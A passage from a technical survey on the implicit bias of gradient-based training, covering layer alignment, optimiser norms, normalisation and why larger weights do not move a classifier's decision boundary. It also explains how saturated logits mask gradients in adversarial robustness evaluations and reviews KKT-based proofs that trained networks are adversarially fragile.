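For deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices with no ReLU in between, Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove that nearly all of it goes into one. They consider networks with a single output, trained on linearly separable data from a starting point no worse than the zero predictor. Gradient flow then conserves a whole matrix for each pair of adjacent layers:

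$$W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}-W_kW_k^\top=\text{constant}.$$

The diagonal entries of this matrix are, up to sign, the single-neuron differences of Du and colleagues. The off-diagonal entries are new and involve pairs of neurons.

If the weights start out so small that the constant is practically zero, the matrices $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ and $W_kW_k^\top$ are equal. The two layers then have the same non-zero singular values, and layer $k$ produces its output in the directions that layer $k+1$ stretches. The last layer of a one-output network is a single row, so it has only one non-zero singular value. The layer before it can therefore have only one, and so on back to the first. Every layer has rank one, and its output lies along the direction that the next layer stretches most.

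From a general starting point, the ratio of a layer's operator norm to its Frobenius norm approaches 1 as the weights grow. Ji and Telgarsky show that $\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_2^2$ never exceeds a number $D$ that depends only on the initial weights. If $D$ is 10 and a layer's squared Frobenius norm has reached 1,000, its squared operator norm is at least 990, so its operator norm is at least about 99.5% of its Frobenius norm. The layers also align, so the ratio of the norm of their product to the product of their norms approaches 1. For a linear network, the norm of the product is the Lipschitz constant, so the product bound becomes exact in the limit.

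The single output matters here because a network with ten classes can have ten non-zero singular values in its last layer, and the argument from small weights then allows up to ten in every layer.

### How much holds for ReLU networks

The ReLU can keep a layer from approaching rank one even when the network has a single output. For example, a network with two hidden neurons might be trained on two examples, $(1,0)$ with label +1 and $(0,1)$ with label −1, with the first neuron responding only to the first example and the second neuron only to the second. Training then consists of two problems that share no active weights. If the two neurons' weights start at the same size, they grow at the same speed, and the first layer approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. The layer then has two equal singular values, so its operator norm stays at about 71% of its Frobenius norm however long training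 continues.

Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon*, extend parts of the linear theory to nonlinear networks. For bias-free networks with one output, they prove the stronger conservation law for groups of neurons that are active on all the training examples, and show that it need not hold for the full matrix of a ReLU layer. They prove a low-rank result only for networks whose last few layers are linear. If the norms of these layers diverge, the ratio of operator norm to Frobenius norm stays above a level that depends only on the architecture. The proof assumes that each weight eventually stops changing sign.

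The guarantee for the other layers is weaker. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that the parameter vector of a homogeneous ReLU network, divided by its length, converges under gradient flow once the loss is low enough. Since every layer ends up with an equal share of that length, the ratio of operator norm to Frobenius norm converges to a positive constant in each layer. The two norms therefore grow at the same rate in the long run, but the ratio may be well below 1 and the product bound may be loose.

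In their earlier work, Ji and Telgarsky measured the ratio in the three fully connected layers of AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, during training on CIFAR-10. The matrix shapes allow ratios as small as 0.03, 0.02 and 0.32 in these layers. The measured ratios were much larger, which suggests partial alignment. Le and Jegelka note that the ratio levelled off strictly below 1 for some of these layers, and explain this with their low-rank theorem.

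### Large norms with a small Lipschitz constant

Growing logits force the product of operator norms to grow, but a large product does not imply a large Lipschitz constant. Let a network take a single number $x$ and pass it to two hidden neurons, both with an incoming weight of 10. Their outgoing weights are 10 and −9.9. For positive $x$ the output is

$$10\cdot10x-9.9\cdot10x=x,$$

and for negative $x$ it is zero. The Lipschitz constant is 1. The operator norms of the two layers, however, are 14.1 and 14.1, and their product is about 199. The second layer cancels almost everything that the first one adds.

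Gradient flow cannot reach such a network from small initial weights. The conservation law for pairs of neurons prevents it, although the balance between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights does not, since these are nearly equal. Both neurons are active on the same inputs, so the product of their incoming weights minus the product of their outgoing weights stays constant during training. Here that difference is $100+99=199$, so it would have had to be 199 at the start. Ji and Telgarsky rely on the same constraint in deep linear networks, where they stress that large layers do not by themselves imply a large product.

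Neurons that are active on different examples lack this protection, and trained ReLU networks may have many of them. Operator norms can therefore overstate the sensitivity of the logits even when training has increased the norm of every layer, as Tsuzuku and colleagues' measurements suggested.

### Adam, Muon and the norm that training keeps small

The balance between Frobenius norms is a property of gradient descent. Practitioners usually train with other optimisers, which distribute the growth differently. We can describe several of these as steepest descent, meaning that among all steps of a given size, they pick the one that lowers the loss fastest. The choice of step depends on how we measure its size.

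| Optimiser | Step it takes | How it measures size |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | proportional to the gradient | length of the whole parameter vector |
| Adam (approximately) | the same distance for every weight, up or down | largest single weight |
| Muon | the gradient matrix of each layer with all its non-zero singular values set to 1 | largest operator norm of any layer |

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that this choice also determines which norm stays small relative to the margin. The direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the norm in the table's last column while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution but need not be optimal.

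Training with Muon keeps the operator norm itself small relative to the margin. At a KKT point of Muon's problem all the layers have the same operator norm, because a layer below the maximum could grow and widen the margins without raising that maximum. Additional singular values up to the maximum don't raise it either, so Muon does not favour layers of rank one. Adam controls the operator norm only loosely. A 100-by-100 matrix whose largest entry is 0.1 has an operator norm of 0.1 if it is diagonal and of 10 if all its entries are equal. The norms still go to infinity with all of these optimisers, but the optimisers differ in how large each norm must be for the network to reach a given margin.

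The theorem assumes a learning rate that decays over time, a direction that converges with a positive margin, and a version of Adam without the small constant that practitioners add to avoid division by zero. The network must also be smooth, such as one with squared ReLUs, or meet an extra condition if it uses ordinary ReLUs. The extra condition holds if each neuron eventually stops switching on and off for each training example. Gronich and Vardi report that their own ReLU networks appeared to violate the extra condition.

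The predicted pattern still appeared in two-layer networks trained to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent reached the largest margin relative to the length of the parameter vector, and Muon reached the largest margin relative to the biggest operator norm. Adam and Signum, a close relative that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, did best relative to the largest single weight. The pattern held for both squared and ordinary ReLUs.

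### Normalisation layers

Normalisation breaks the connection between logits and operator norms. The weights just before a batch-normalisation layer are scale-invariant, so doubling them doubles their operator norm but leaves the network's function unchanged.

The growth argument fails for these weights as well. The margins are homogeneous of order 0 in them, so Euler's theorem gives zero in place of the sum $\sum_n q_n e^{-q_n}$ found for the other layers, and their Frobenius norm stays constant under gradient flow. Gradient descent with finite steps does increase the norm, though this doesn't make the logits larger. The norm grows because the gradient is perpendicular to the weights and, by Pythagoras's theorem, a perpendicular step lengthens a vector.

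Small operator norms do not guarantee a stable network either. Soleymani proves this using weight matrices that only rotate their input. Every operator norm is then 1, as is the product of the norms at any depth, yet the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. The activations are linear, so only normalisation can cause the amplification.

A batch of two examples with two features each illustrates this. Each row below is an example, and the normalisation divides each column by its length.

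$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.001&-0.001\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotation $W$ turns the top row of both batches into $(1.4,\ 0.2)$. The normalisation then enlarges the second column about fivefold to bring it back to length 1. This restores the original matrix for $Y$, since its second row is zero. In $X$ it also enlarges the bottom entry of the column from −0.001 to −0.007. The distance between the two batches is 0.0014 initially, 0.007 after one layer, 0.029 after two and 0.11 after three. It grows roughly fourfold with each layer until it is no longer small, so a deeper network can separate batches that start out exponentially closer together.

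This instability can change the prediction. Soleymani adds a linear classifier of norm 1 to the network and shows that the combined network classifies the original input with a fixed margin but misclassifies it after a perturbation whose size shrinks exponentially with depth. In this example, the network is more sensitive than the weights' operator norms indicate.

The theorem describes a worst case in which one of the two batches is rank-deficient, like $Y$, and the perturbation gives it full rank. When Soleymani compared random pairs of nearby inputs, even the 95th percentile of the amplification hardly changed with depth. The theorem's input is also a whole batch, from which the network computes its scaling factors. At prediction time an ordinary classifier uses stored factors and handles each image separately, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

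Some evidence suggests that the type of perturbation matters in trained networks too. Soleymani added noise to CIFAR-10 images and tested a ResNet with 56 layers and batch normalisation. Independent noise on every pixel reduced accuracy much more than noise of the same energy that altered only the image's singular values. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the noise was random rather than adversarial, and the test used only one normalised network, so it cannot show that normalisation causes the difference.

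## Why multiplying the weights does not move the decision boundary

### The case for a small Lipschitz constant

Tsuzuku and colleagues infer from the existence of adversarial examples that the slope around the data must be large, and set out to bound it. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes networks with a high Lipschitz constant as vulnerable to attack, which is link 3.

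The argument works well if the logit margin stays the same. Suppose the correct logit leads by 10. In a network with a Lipschitz constant of 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes that lead by at most 0.28, so no attack of this size can succeed. With a Lipschitz constant of 200, the same movement could change the lead by up to 28, and the certified radius drops from 3.5 to 0.035. A guarantee based on a Lipschitz bound holds against every attack, including future ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues wanted such a guarantee because new attacks had repeatedly defeated defences supported only by experiments.

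Training with cross-entropy does increase the Lipschitz constant, because it increases the margins, which cannot keep growing without raising the constant. Operator norms can grow without much effect on it. Suppose a network has a single output, positive for one class and negative for the other, and two training examples with opposite labels are a distance $d$ apart. If the outputs are $M$ and $-M$, the output changes by $2M$ over that distance, so the Lipschitz constant is at least $2M/d$. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving the cross-entropy to zero on a training set with both labels therefore sends the Lipschitz constant to infinity. In this calculation, however, the slope is large only because the margin is large, and a larger margin makes an attack harder.

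### What scaling leaves unchanged

The objection to link 3, stated by Vardi and colleagues, is that multiplying all the parameters of a homogeneous network by $c > 0$ leaves every predicted class unchanged. The nearest input with a different class therefore stays the same, so the robust radius depends on the direction of the parameter vector but not on its length.

Béthune and colleagues make the same argument in reverse. Dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant $K$ gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness. This does not require homogeneity, because dividing the last layer's weights and biases by $K$ divides the logits of any network by $K$. Rescaling can therefore give a classifier any positive Lipschitz constant, so the constant alone does not show how robust the classifier is.

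For example, a classifier with logit $3x_1+4x_2$ predicts class A when the logit is positive and class B when it is negative. At the input $(1,1)$, which belongs to class A, the logit is 7. It falls fastest in the direction opposite to $(3,4)$, by $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ per unit of distance, and reaches zero after $7/5=1.4$. Multiplying both weights by 10 raises the logit to 70 and the slope to 50, so the distance to the boundary is still 1.4. The boundary is the same line in both cases, since $30x_1+40x_2=0$ and $3x_1+4x_2=0$ have the same solutions.

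Tsuzuku and colleagues' certificate behaves in the same way. It is the logit margin divided by $\sqrt2\,K$, and scaling multiplies both by $c^L$. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use a finer version that gives each pair of classes its own constant. If $y$ is the correct class and $K_{yi}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference $z_y-z_i$, no perturbation shorter than

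$$\min_{i\neq y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}{K_{yi}}$$

can change the prediction. In the two-layer example from the first section, the difference $2x_1-x_2$ has a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt5$ and equals 1 at $(1,1)$. The finer certificate is therefore $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45, which is the true robust radius, whereas the general formula gave 0.35. Neither value changes when the weights double.

Fazlyab and colleagues also warn against relying on the margin alone. Cross-entropy training increases the logit margin, but the distance to the boundary need not increase with it, for example when the output changes rapidly near the boundary. Scaling the weights is the simplest case, since it enlarges the margin without moving the boundary. Training for robustness therefore has to reward the ratio of the margin to the network's Lipschitz constant $K$. Tsuzuku and colleagues do this by adding $\sqrt2\,rK$ to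 every wrong logit during training, where $r$ is the radius they want to certify. Multiplying the weights scales this term and the margin by the same factor, so larger weights alone cannot make the margin exceed it.

### What scaling changes

The probabilities do depend on the size of the weights. Moving from $(1,1)$ by 1.5 along the shortest path across the boundary leads to $(0.1,-0.2)$, where the logit is $-0.5$ and the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.62. With weights ten times larger, the logit at the same point is $-5$ and the probability is 0.99.

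Scaling up the weights doesn't help an attacker who only needs a wrong answer, because the decision boundary is still 1.4 away from the input. It does help if the attacker needs the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong class. The input must then move far enough to reach a logit of $-2.2$, which is a distance of 1.84 before the scaling and 1.44 after it.

The loss gradient changes far more. For this classifier, its length is the slope of the logit times the probability of the wrong class. At $(1,1)$, this is $5\times0.0009$, or about 0.005, with the original weights, and $50\times 4\times10^{-31}$, or about $2\times10^{-29}$, with the larger weights. The gradient shrinks because the probability falls by a factor of about $10^{27}$ while the slope grows only tenfold.

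In exact arithmetic, the gradient would still point straight at the boundary. But neural networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. The probability of the correct class differs from 1 by only $4\times10^{-31}$, so it rounds to exactly 1. Subtracting the label, also 1, gives zero, so the computed gradient vanishes. For a classifier with one logit, this happens once the logit exceeds about 17.

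With several classes the gradient disappears in two stages. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla z_i .$$

The first coefficient rounds to zero once the correct logit leads by about 17. The remaining terms stay nonzero at larger leads because single precision can store very small numbers more accurately than numbers very close to 1. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives the smallest positive value as $1.4\times10^{-45}$, which $e^{-m}$ reaches at a lead $m$ of about 103. Between these two leads, the computed gradient still includes the terms for raising the wrong logits but not the term for lowering the correct one. At larger leads, the whole computed gradient is zero.

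### How large logits hide adversarial examples

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common way to test a network's robustness. It repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the loss, moving it back into the permitted region if necessary. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value rises or falls by the same amount. The size of the gradient then makes no difference unless an entry becomes exactly zero, in which case that pixel stops changing. The attack then fails through gradient masking by large logits, even though the adversarial example is as close as before.

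*Busting the Paper Ballot* describes a recent case in which image classifiers had zero gradients at the softmax layer over 20 steps of PGD. The paper attributes these to 32-bit arithmetic and to the reduced-precision format that PyTorch uses on some hardware.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced the same effect by design. It trains a network with a softmax that first divides the logits by a temperature $T$, then uses the resulting probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape, also at temperature $T$. The second network is then used at temperature 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that a softmax at temperature $T$ is an ordinary softmax applied to logits divided by $T$. Returning to temperature 1 therefore makes the softmax inputs $T$ times larger than in training. At $T=100$, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks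 and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the probabilities of the wrong classes are so small that a computer rounds them to zero.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) shows that returning the softmax inputs to an ordinary size restores the gradients. The attack then works, and the distilled network is no more secure than one trained without distillation.

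### Croce and Hein's test

To isolate the effect of scale, Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. All four versions make the same prediction for every image, so they have the same robustness. Croce and Hein attacked each version on 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

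Without rescaling, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to restore the gradients and give a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack.

Further attacks on the same model, run on the whole test set with the logits at their original size, show how large the error was. The three PGD attacks in the table differ only in the loss they increase.

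| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 78.94% |
| PGD, gap between the best wrong logit and the correct one | 40.21% |
| PGD, the same gap divided by the spread of the logits | 50.03% |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | 47.99% |
| AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks | 40.22% |

The cross-entropy attack fails on almost every image that the model classifies correctly, but other attacks succeed on about half of them. Trying different step sizes would not have exposed the problem, since Croce and Hein ran the cross-entropy attack with three step sizes, with and without momentum, and measured a robust accuracy of 78.94% each time. The model's developers had not made the mistake of relying on this attack alone, since they had reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%.

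Attacks that never compute a gradient can fail in a similar way. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They multiplied its logits by a large constant at test time. This could not change its accuracy on unaltered reviews, which stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. When the model is almost 100% confident whatever the input, changing one word hardly affects the probabilities, so they provide little guidance for a search that relies on them. Dividing the logits by a large constant can have the same effect, because all the probabilities are then nearly equal. Under an attack that alters single characters, this raised accuracy from 20.11% to 32.18%.

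Large logits can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues found that normalising the gradients during training, a step in one recent method of adversarial training, raised the average confidence of an otherwise ordinary model from 97.08% to 99.96%. The model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 47.22%, but most of the apparent gains in robustness disappeared when the attacker rescaled the logits first.

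### How evaluations guard against it

One safeguard is to use a loss that does not saturate when computing the attack. Croce and Hein credit one such loss to Carlini and Wagner: the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. This gap involves no probabilities, but it still grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio, divides the gap by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 7, 2 and −3, with the first class correct, the loss is $-5/10=-0.5$, and it stays at −0.5 when the logits are multiplied by 10.

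This loss does not always give the strongest attack. In the table, the model still classified 50.03% of the images correctly when attacked with this loss, against 40.21% with the plain gap. The result depends on the step size, and a larger step lowered the 50.03% to 44.45%. Croce and Hein also compared the best result for each loss on each model, over all their versions of PGD. The plain gap was worse than this loss by up to 21 percentage points and never better by more than 5.

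Another safeguard is to keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits before each step. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that divides all the logits by the gap between the largest two and treats this gap as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example with weights $(3,4)$, the logits of 7 and 70 both become 1, and both loss gradients have length 0.19. Yu and colleagues derive the best factor by which to multiply the rescaled logits, and report that their version makes stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy, the logit gap or the difference of logits ratio on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Raina and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators of text classifiers adjust the softmax temperature before running the attack.

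Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks so that the evaluation does not depend on a single loss. Two are PGD-style attacks, one on cross-entropy and one on the difference of logits ratio. The third looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. For all but one of 49 published defences, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. Large logits explain only some of these drops, since weak attack settings and other kinds of masking also inflate measured robustness.

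Yu and colleagues call AutoAttack the de facto standard for measuring robustness, but they cite evidence that it still overestimates the robustness of defences that combine several networks. Any experiment that changes the loss or limits the weights is likely to also change the size of the logits, so its results mean little if they come only from a cross-entropy attack in single precision.

### Where the rescaling argument stops

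The argument requires every part of the logits to grow by the same factor, and biases can prevent this. In the two-layer example, adding a bias of 1 to the first logit gives a robust radius of 0.89 at $(1,1)$. Doubling every parameter increases the bias by a smaller factor than the rest of the logits, so the radius falls to 0.67. With a bias of 0.5 on the second logit instead, doubling every parameter increases the radius from 0.22 to 0.34. Multiplying the parameters by larger factors brings both radii closer to 0.45, the value without a bias.

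In a plain ReLU network without biases, the boundary does not move even if the layers grow at different rates. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 2 and the second's by 50 multiplies every logit by 100 and leaves every prediction unchanged. In a network with residual connections, uneven growth can move the boundary. Suppose that in the logit $3x_1+4x_2$ the first term passes through a layer and the second bypasses it. Making that layer's weights ten times larger gives $30x_1+4x_2$. The logit at $(1,1)$ rises from 7 to 34, but the distance from that point to the boundary shrinks from 1.4 to 1.12. The boundary can also move when some weights within a layer grow faster than others. In these cases the parameter vector changes direction as well as length, and the rescaling argument does not determine which direction results from training.

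Some applications also use the probabilities themselves. A classifier is calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Raina and colleagues' original film-review model was already overconfident, with an average confidence of 97.08% and an accuracy of 88.96%. Multiplying its logits raised the average confidence to 99.98% without changing the accuracy.

This matters if a system passes uncertain cases to a person. With a threshold of 90% confidence, a system using weights $(3,4)$ refers every input within 0.44 of the boundary, while one using $(30,40)$ refers only those within 0.044. The adversarial example at $(0.1,-0.2)$ lies 0.1 beyond the boundary, so the first system would send it to a person and the second would accept the wrong answer. Both classifiers have the same robust radius, but the system with the larger weights is easier to fool.

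## Proofs about the direction the weights converge to

In a homogeneous network, weight growth can change the robust radius only if the direction of the parameter vector also changes. Under an exponential-tailed loss, the direction changes because growth alters how much each training example counts.

### How growth favours the closest examples

Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, each example moves the parameters in the direction that increases its own margin, with weight $e^{-q}$ for an example with margin $q$. Examples with margins of 1 and 2 have weights in the ratio 2.7 to 1. If the logits grow tenfold, the margins become 10 and 20 and the ratio becomes about 22,000 to 1. Training then depends almost entirely on the examples with the smallest margins, and it keeps turning the parameter vector towards directions that increase those margins.

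Soudry and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, the weights come to point in the same direction as those of a hard-margin support vector machine. This older method finds the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. An example's margin divided by the length of the weight vector equals its distance from the boundary. As the weights grow, their direction therefore approaches the one that makes the closest training examples as safe from Euclidean perturbations as a linear boundary through the origin can.

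### The KKT theorem

Results by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky together give a counterpart for homogeneous ReLU networks $\Phi$ with two classes, labelled $y_n=\pm1$. Once gradient flow has brought the training loss low enough, the direction of the parameters converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\,\Phi(\theta;x_n)\ge1\ \text{ for every } n.$$

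Besides meeting the constraints, a KKT point satisfies

$$\theta=\sum_n\lambda_n\,y_n\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_n),\qquad \lambda_n\ge0,$$

where $\lambda_n$ is zero unless example $n$ has a margin of exactly 1. The numbers $\lambda_n$ are what remains of the exponential weights, since examples with larger margins have lost all their influence in the limit.

The margin in this problem is measured in parameter space. The problem is to find the smallest weights that keep every output at least 1, without considering how far an input has to move to change its classification. For a linear classifier, minimizing the weights also maximizes the smallest such distance, but with a hidden layer the two goals can have very different solutions.

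### A robust network and a cheaper one

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with orthogonal inputs. In a version of their example that is easy to check by hand, each input has 10,000 coordinates, and there are 2,500 training examples, half positive and half negative. Each example has the value 100 in a different coordinate and zero everywhere else.

One network uses a separate neuron for each example. Each neuron has a weight of 0.02 on its example's coordinate, a bias of −1 and an output weight of +1 or −1. Its input is $0.02\times100-1=1$ on its own example and −1 on all the others. To change a prediction, an attacker has to lower the example's own coordinate by 50 or raise another coordinate by more than 50, so the robust radius is 50.

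Another network uses only two neurons and no biases. One neuron adds up the coordinates that belong to positive examples, each with a weight of 0.01, the other does the same for the negative examples, and the output is the first sum minus the second. This network also gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. But an attacker can lower each of the 1,250 positive coordinates and raise each of the 1,250 negative ones by 0.04. On a positive example, this changes each neuron's contribution by 0.5, which brings the output from 1 to 0. The perturbation has length $0.04\times\sqrt{2500}=2$, so the robust radius has fallen from 50 to 2.

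The max-margin problem strongly favours the fragile network. If each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced, as gradient flow tends to make them, the squared norm is about 5,001 for the robust network and 1.41 for the fragile one. Nearly all of the robust network's norm comes from the biases that keep its neurons inactive on other examples. The two-neuron network is a KKT point among networks without biases. When biases are allowed, the corresponding KKT point has a squared norm of 1.34 and the same robust radius of 2.

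### Every KKT point is fragile

Vardi and colleagues' first theorem shows that robust networks exist for a wide range of data. Suppose that all inputs have length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, and that the inner product of any two is at most $\kappa d$ in size, with $\kappa<1$. Give each example its own neuron with

$$w_j=\frac{2x_j}{d(1-\kappa)},\qquad b_j=-\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa},\qquad v_j=y_j,$$

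where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights, $b_j$ is the bias and $v_j$ the output weight. As in the example, the neuron's input is 1 on its own training example and at most −1 on every other. A perturbation of length $(1-\kappa)\sqrt d/4$ changes the input of any neuron by at most ½, so no neuron switches on or off and the prediction stays the same. The robust radius is therefore of order $\sqrt d$. No classifier can do better than this order when both classes are present, because two inputs of length $\sqrt d$ are never more than $2\sqrt d$ apart.

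Their second theorem concerns the networks that training converges to. Let $m$ be the number of training examples, $p$ the largest inner product between two of them in absolute value, and $s$ the smaller class's share of the data. (Vardi and colleagues use the letter $c$ for both $\kappa$ and $s$, which have nothing to do with each other.) If

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

then for every KKT network with one hidden layer there is a single vector

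$$z=\eta\sum_n y_n x_n,\qquad \|z\|\ \text{of order}\ \frac1s\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

that defeats the network on the whole training set. Subtracting $z$ from any positive example brings the output to −1 or below, and adding it to any negative example brings the output to 1 or above.

The direction of $z$ depends only on the training data. The theorem therefore applies to networks of any width, trained from any starting point, as long as training reaches a low loss. It also reproduces two familiar observations about adversarial examples: one perturbation often works on many images, and a perturbation found for one network often causes another to misclassify.

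With $d=10{,}000$ and exactly orthogonal examples, the theorem allows up to 3,333 of them. With that many examples, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is about 1.7, while the inputs have length 100 and the robust construction has a guaranteed radius of 25. The result is much weaker for randomly chosen directions. Two random inputs have an inner product of around 100, and the largest inner product among a dozen inputs is typically around 270, so the theorem allows only about a dozen examples. Then $\sqrt{d/m}$ is about 29, which is no smaller than the robust network's guarantee of 24, even before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. For random data, the perturbation becomes smaller than the robust radius only at higher dimensions, since the perturbation grows roughly like $d^{1/4}$ and the radius like $d^{1/2}$.

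### Why the proof works

The KKT conditions fix the form of every neuron:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_n\lambda_n y_n g_{nj}\,x_n,\qquad b_j=v_j\sum_n\lambda_n y_n g_{nj}.$$

Here $g_{nj}$ is 1 if example $n$ activates neuron $j$, 0 if it does not, and a number between 0 and 1 if the neuron is exactly at its threshold. If a neuron's output weight is positive, its incoming weights are therefore a sum of positive examples minus a sum of negative ones. The signs are reversed if the output weight is negative.

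These formulas rule out the robust construction. If a neuron's incoming weights are $2x_j/d$, a single term of the sum, its bias must be $2/d$, not the −1 that the construction uses.

Because the examples are nearly orthogonal, a step along $-\sum_n y_n x_n$ lowers the input of every positive neuron and raises the input of every negative one. At a positive example, a negative neuron may start below its threshold, but the conditions limit how far below. The first part of the step brings all the negative neurons up to their thresholds, and the rest makes them reduce the output. Vardi and colleagues also show that every training example has a margin of exactly 1, so reducing the output by 2 is enough to reach −1.

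The negative neurons must respond strongly to this step, because they also have to give every negative example a margin of 1. The combined response grows with the number of negative examples, and a multiple $\eta$ of order $1/(sm)$ is sufficient. The sum of $m$ nearly orthogonal vectors of length $\sqrt d$ has length about $\sqrt{md}$, which gives the bound on $\|z\|$. The perturbation combines the small contributions that individual examples make to the network's fragility.

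### How far the theorem reaches

The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and only the training examples. For images of CIFAR-10's size, the limit on $m$ would allow at most 1,024 of the 50,000 training examples, even if all of them were orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues prove a variant in which the conditions apply only to the examples with a margin of exactly 1, but nobody knows before training how many there will be.

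Their experiments suggest that the effect extends well beyond the cases covered by the proof. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on random inputs of 100 to 1,000 dimensions with random labels, raising the learning rate until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. The largest training sets had $d^{1.5}$ examples, or about 31,600 at $d=1{,}000$. In every setting, at least 92% of the examples lay on the margin, which they defined as having an output within 10% of the smallest. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the predictions for all of these examples. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. A network can only memorize random labels, so these experiments provide little evidence about networks trained on images.

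*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples and to training sets larger than the dimension. It assumes the data form $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length $\sqrt d$, and that all examples in a cluster share a label. About $k(\ln d)^2$ training examples are then enough for every KKT network to classify new examples correctly with high probability. If both classes have a fixed share of the clusters, one shared perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ makes the network misclassify new examples with the same probability. A network with one neuron per cluster would have a robust radius of at least $\sqrt d/8$.

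Near a given input, the robust network responds only to changes in the direction of one cluster. A linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the cluster centres, signed by their labels, responds to changes in all $k$ directions at once, which makes its slope about $\sqrt k$ times larger for the same output. Frei and colleagues prove that the KKT networks, though nonlinear, behave like this linear classifier and so share its sensitivity. High accuracy does not require this sensitivity. When the clusters are tight, assigning each input the label of its nearest training example is just as accurate, and fooling that rule takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$.

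These guarantees also need a very high dimension. At $d=10{,}000$, with orthogonal centres and noise of 0.01 per coordinate, Frei and colleagues' conditions allow at most $k=26$ clusters. The fooling perturbation has size about 20 times an unspecified constant, while the robust network is guaranteed to withstand perturbations up to size 12.5. The theorem clearly separates the two networks only as $d$ and $k$ grow.

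### Data that fill only part of the input space

Melamed and colleagues (2023) studied a different source of fragility in networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lie exactly in a linear subspace. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is a combination of training inputs, so it also lies in that subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value. This part has no effect on the output for training and test examples, which lie in the subspace, but it does affect the output when an attacker moves an input in a perpendicular direction.

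This mechanism suggests two remedies. Smaller initial weights reduce the perpendicular part, and weight decay shrinks it exponentially because no gradient from the data replaces what the decay removes.

In this setting, growing weights also make the network more robust, but much more slowly. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, point out that this fragility disappears at convergence, because the KKT conditions require the perpendicular part to be zero. The other weights grow without bound and eventually dwarf the perpendicular weights, which do not shrink in absolute terms. But in a two-layer network the norm grows only like $(\log t)^{1/2}$, so the initial weights can matter throughout any realistic training run.

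Haldar and colleagues identify a related weakness that remains at convergence. In their model, each cluster lies near a low-dimensional surface and has a small random offset in the full space. Training can use these offsets to tell the clusters apart, which gives the weights a component outside the directions in which the data vary. The offset hardly changes within a cluster, so this component acts like an additional bias, but an attacker can move the input along it. Haldar and colleagues prove that the perturbation needed to fool a KKT network shrinks as the number of unused dimensions grows. If the attack limits the change to each coordinate separately, the required change tends to zero.

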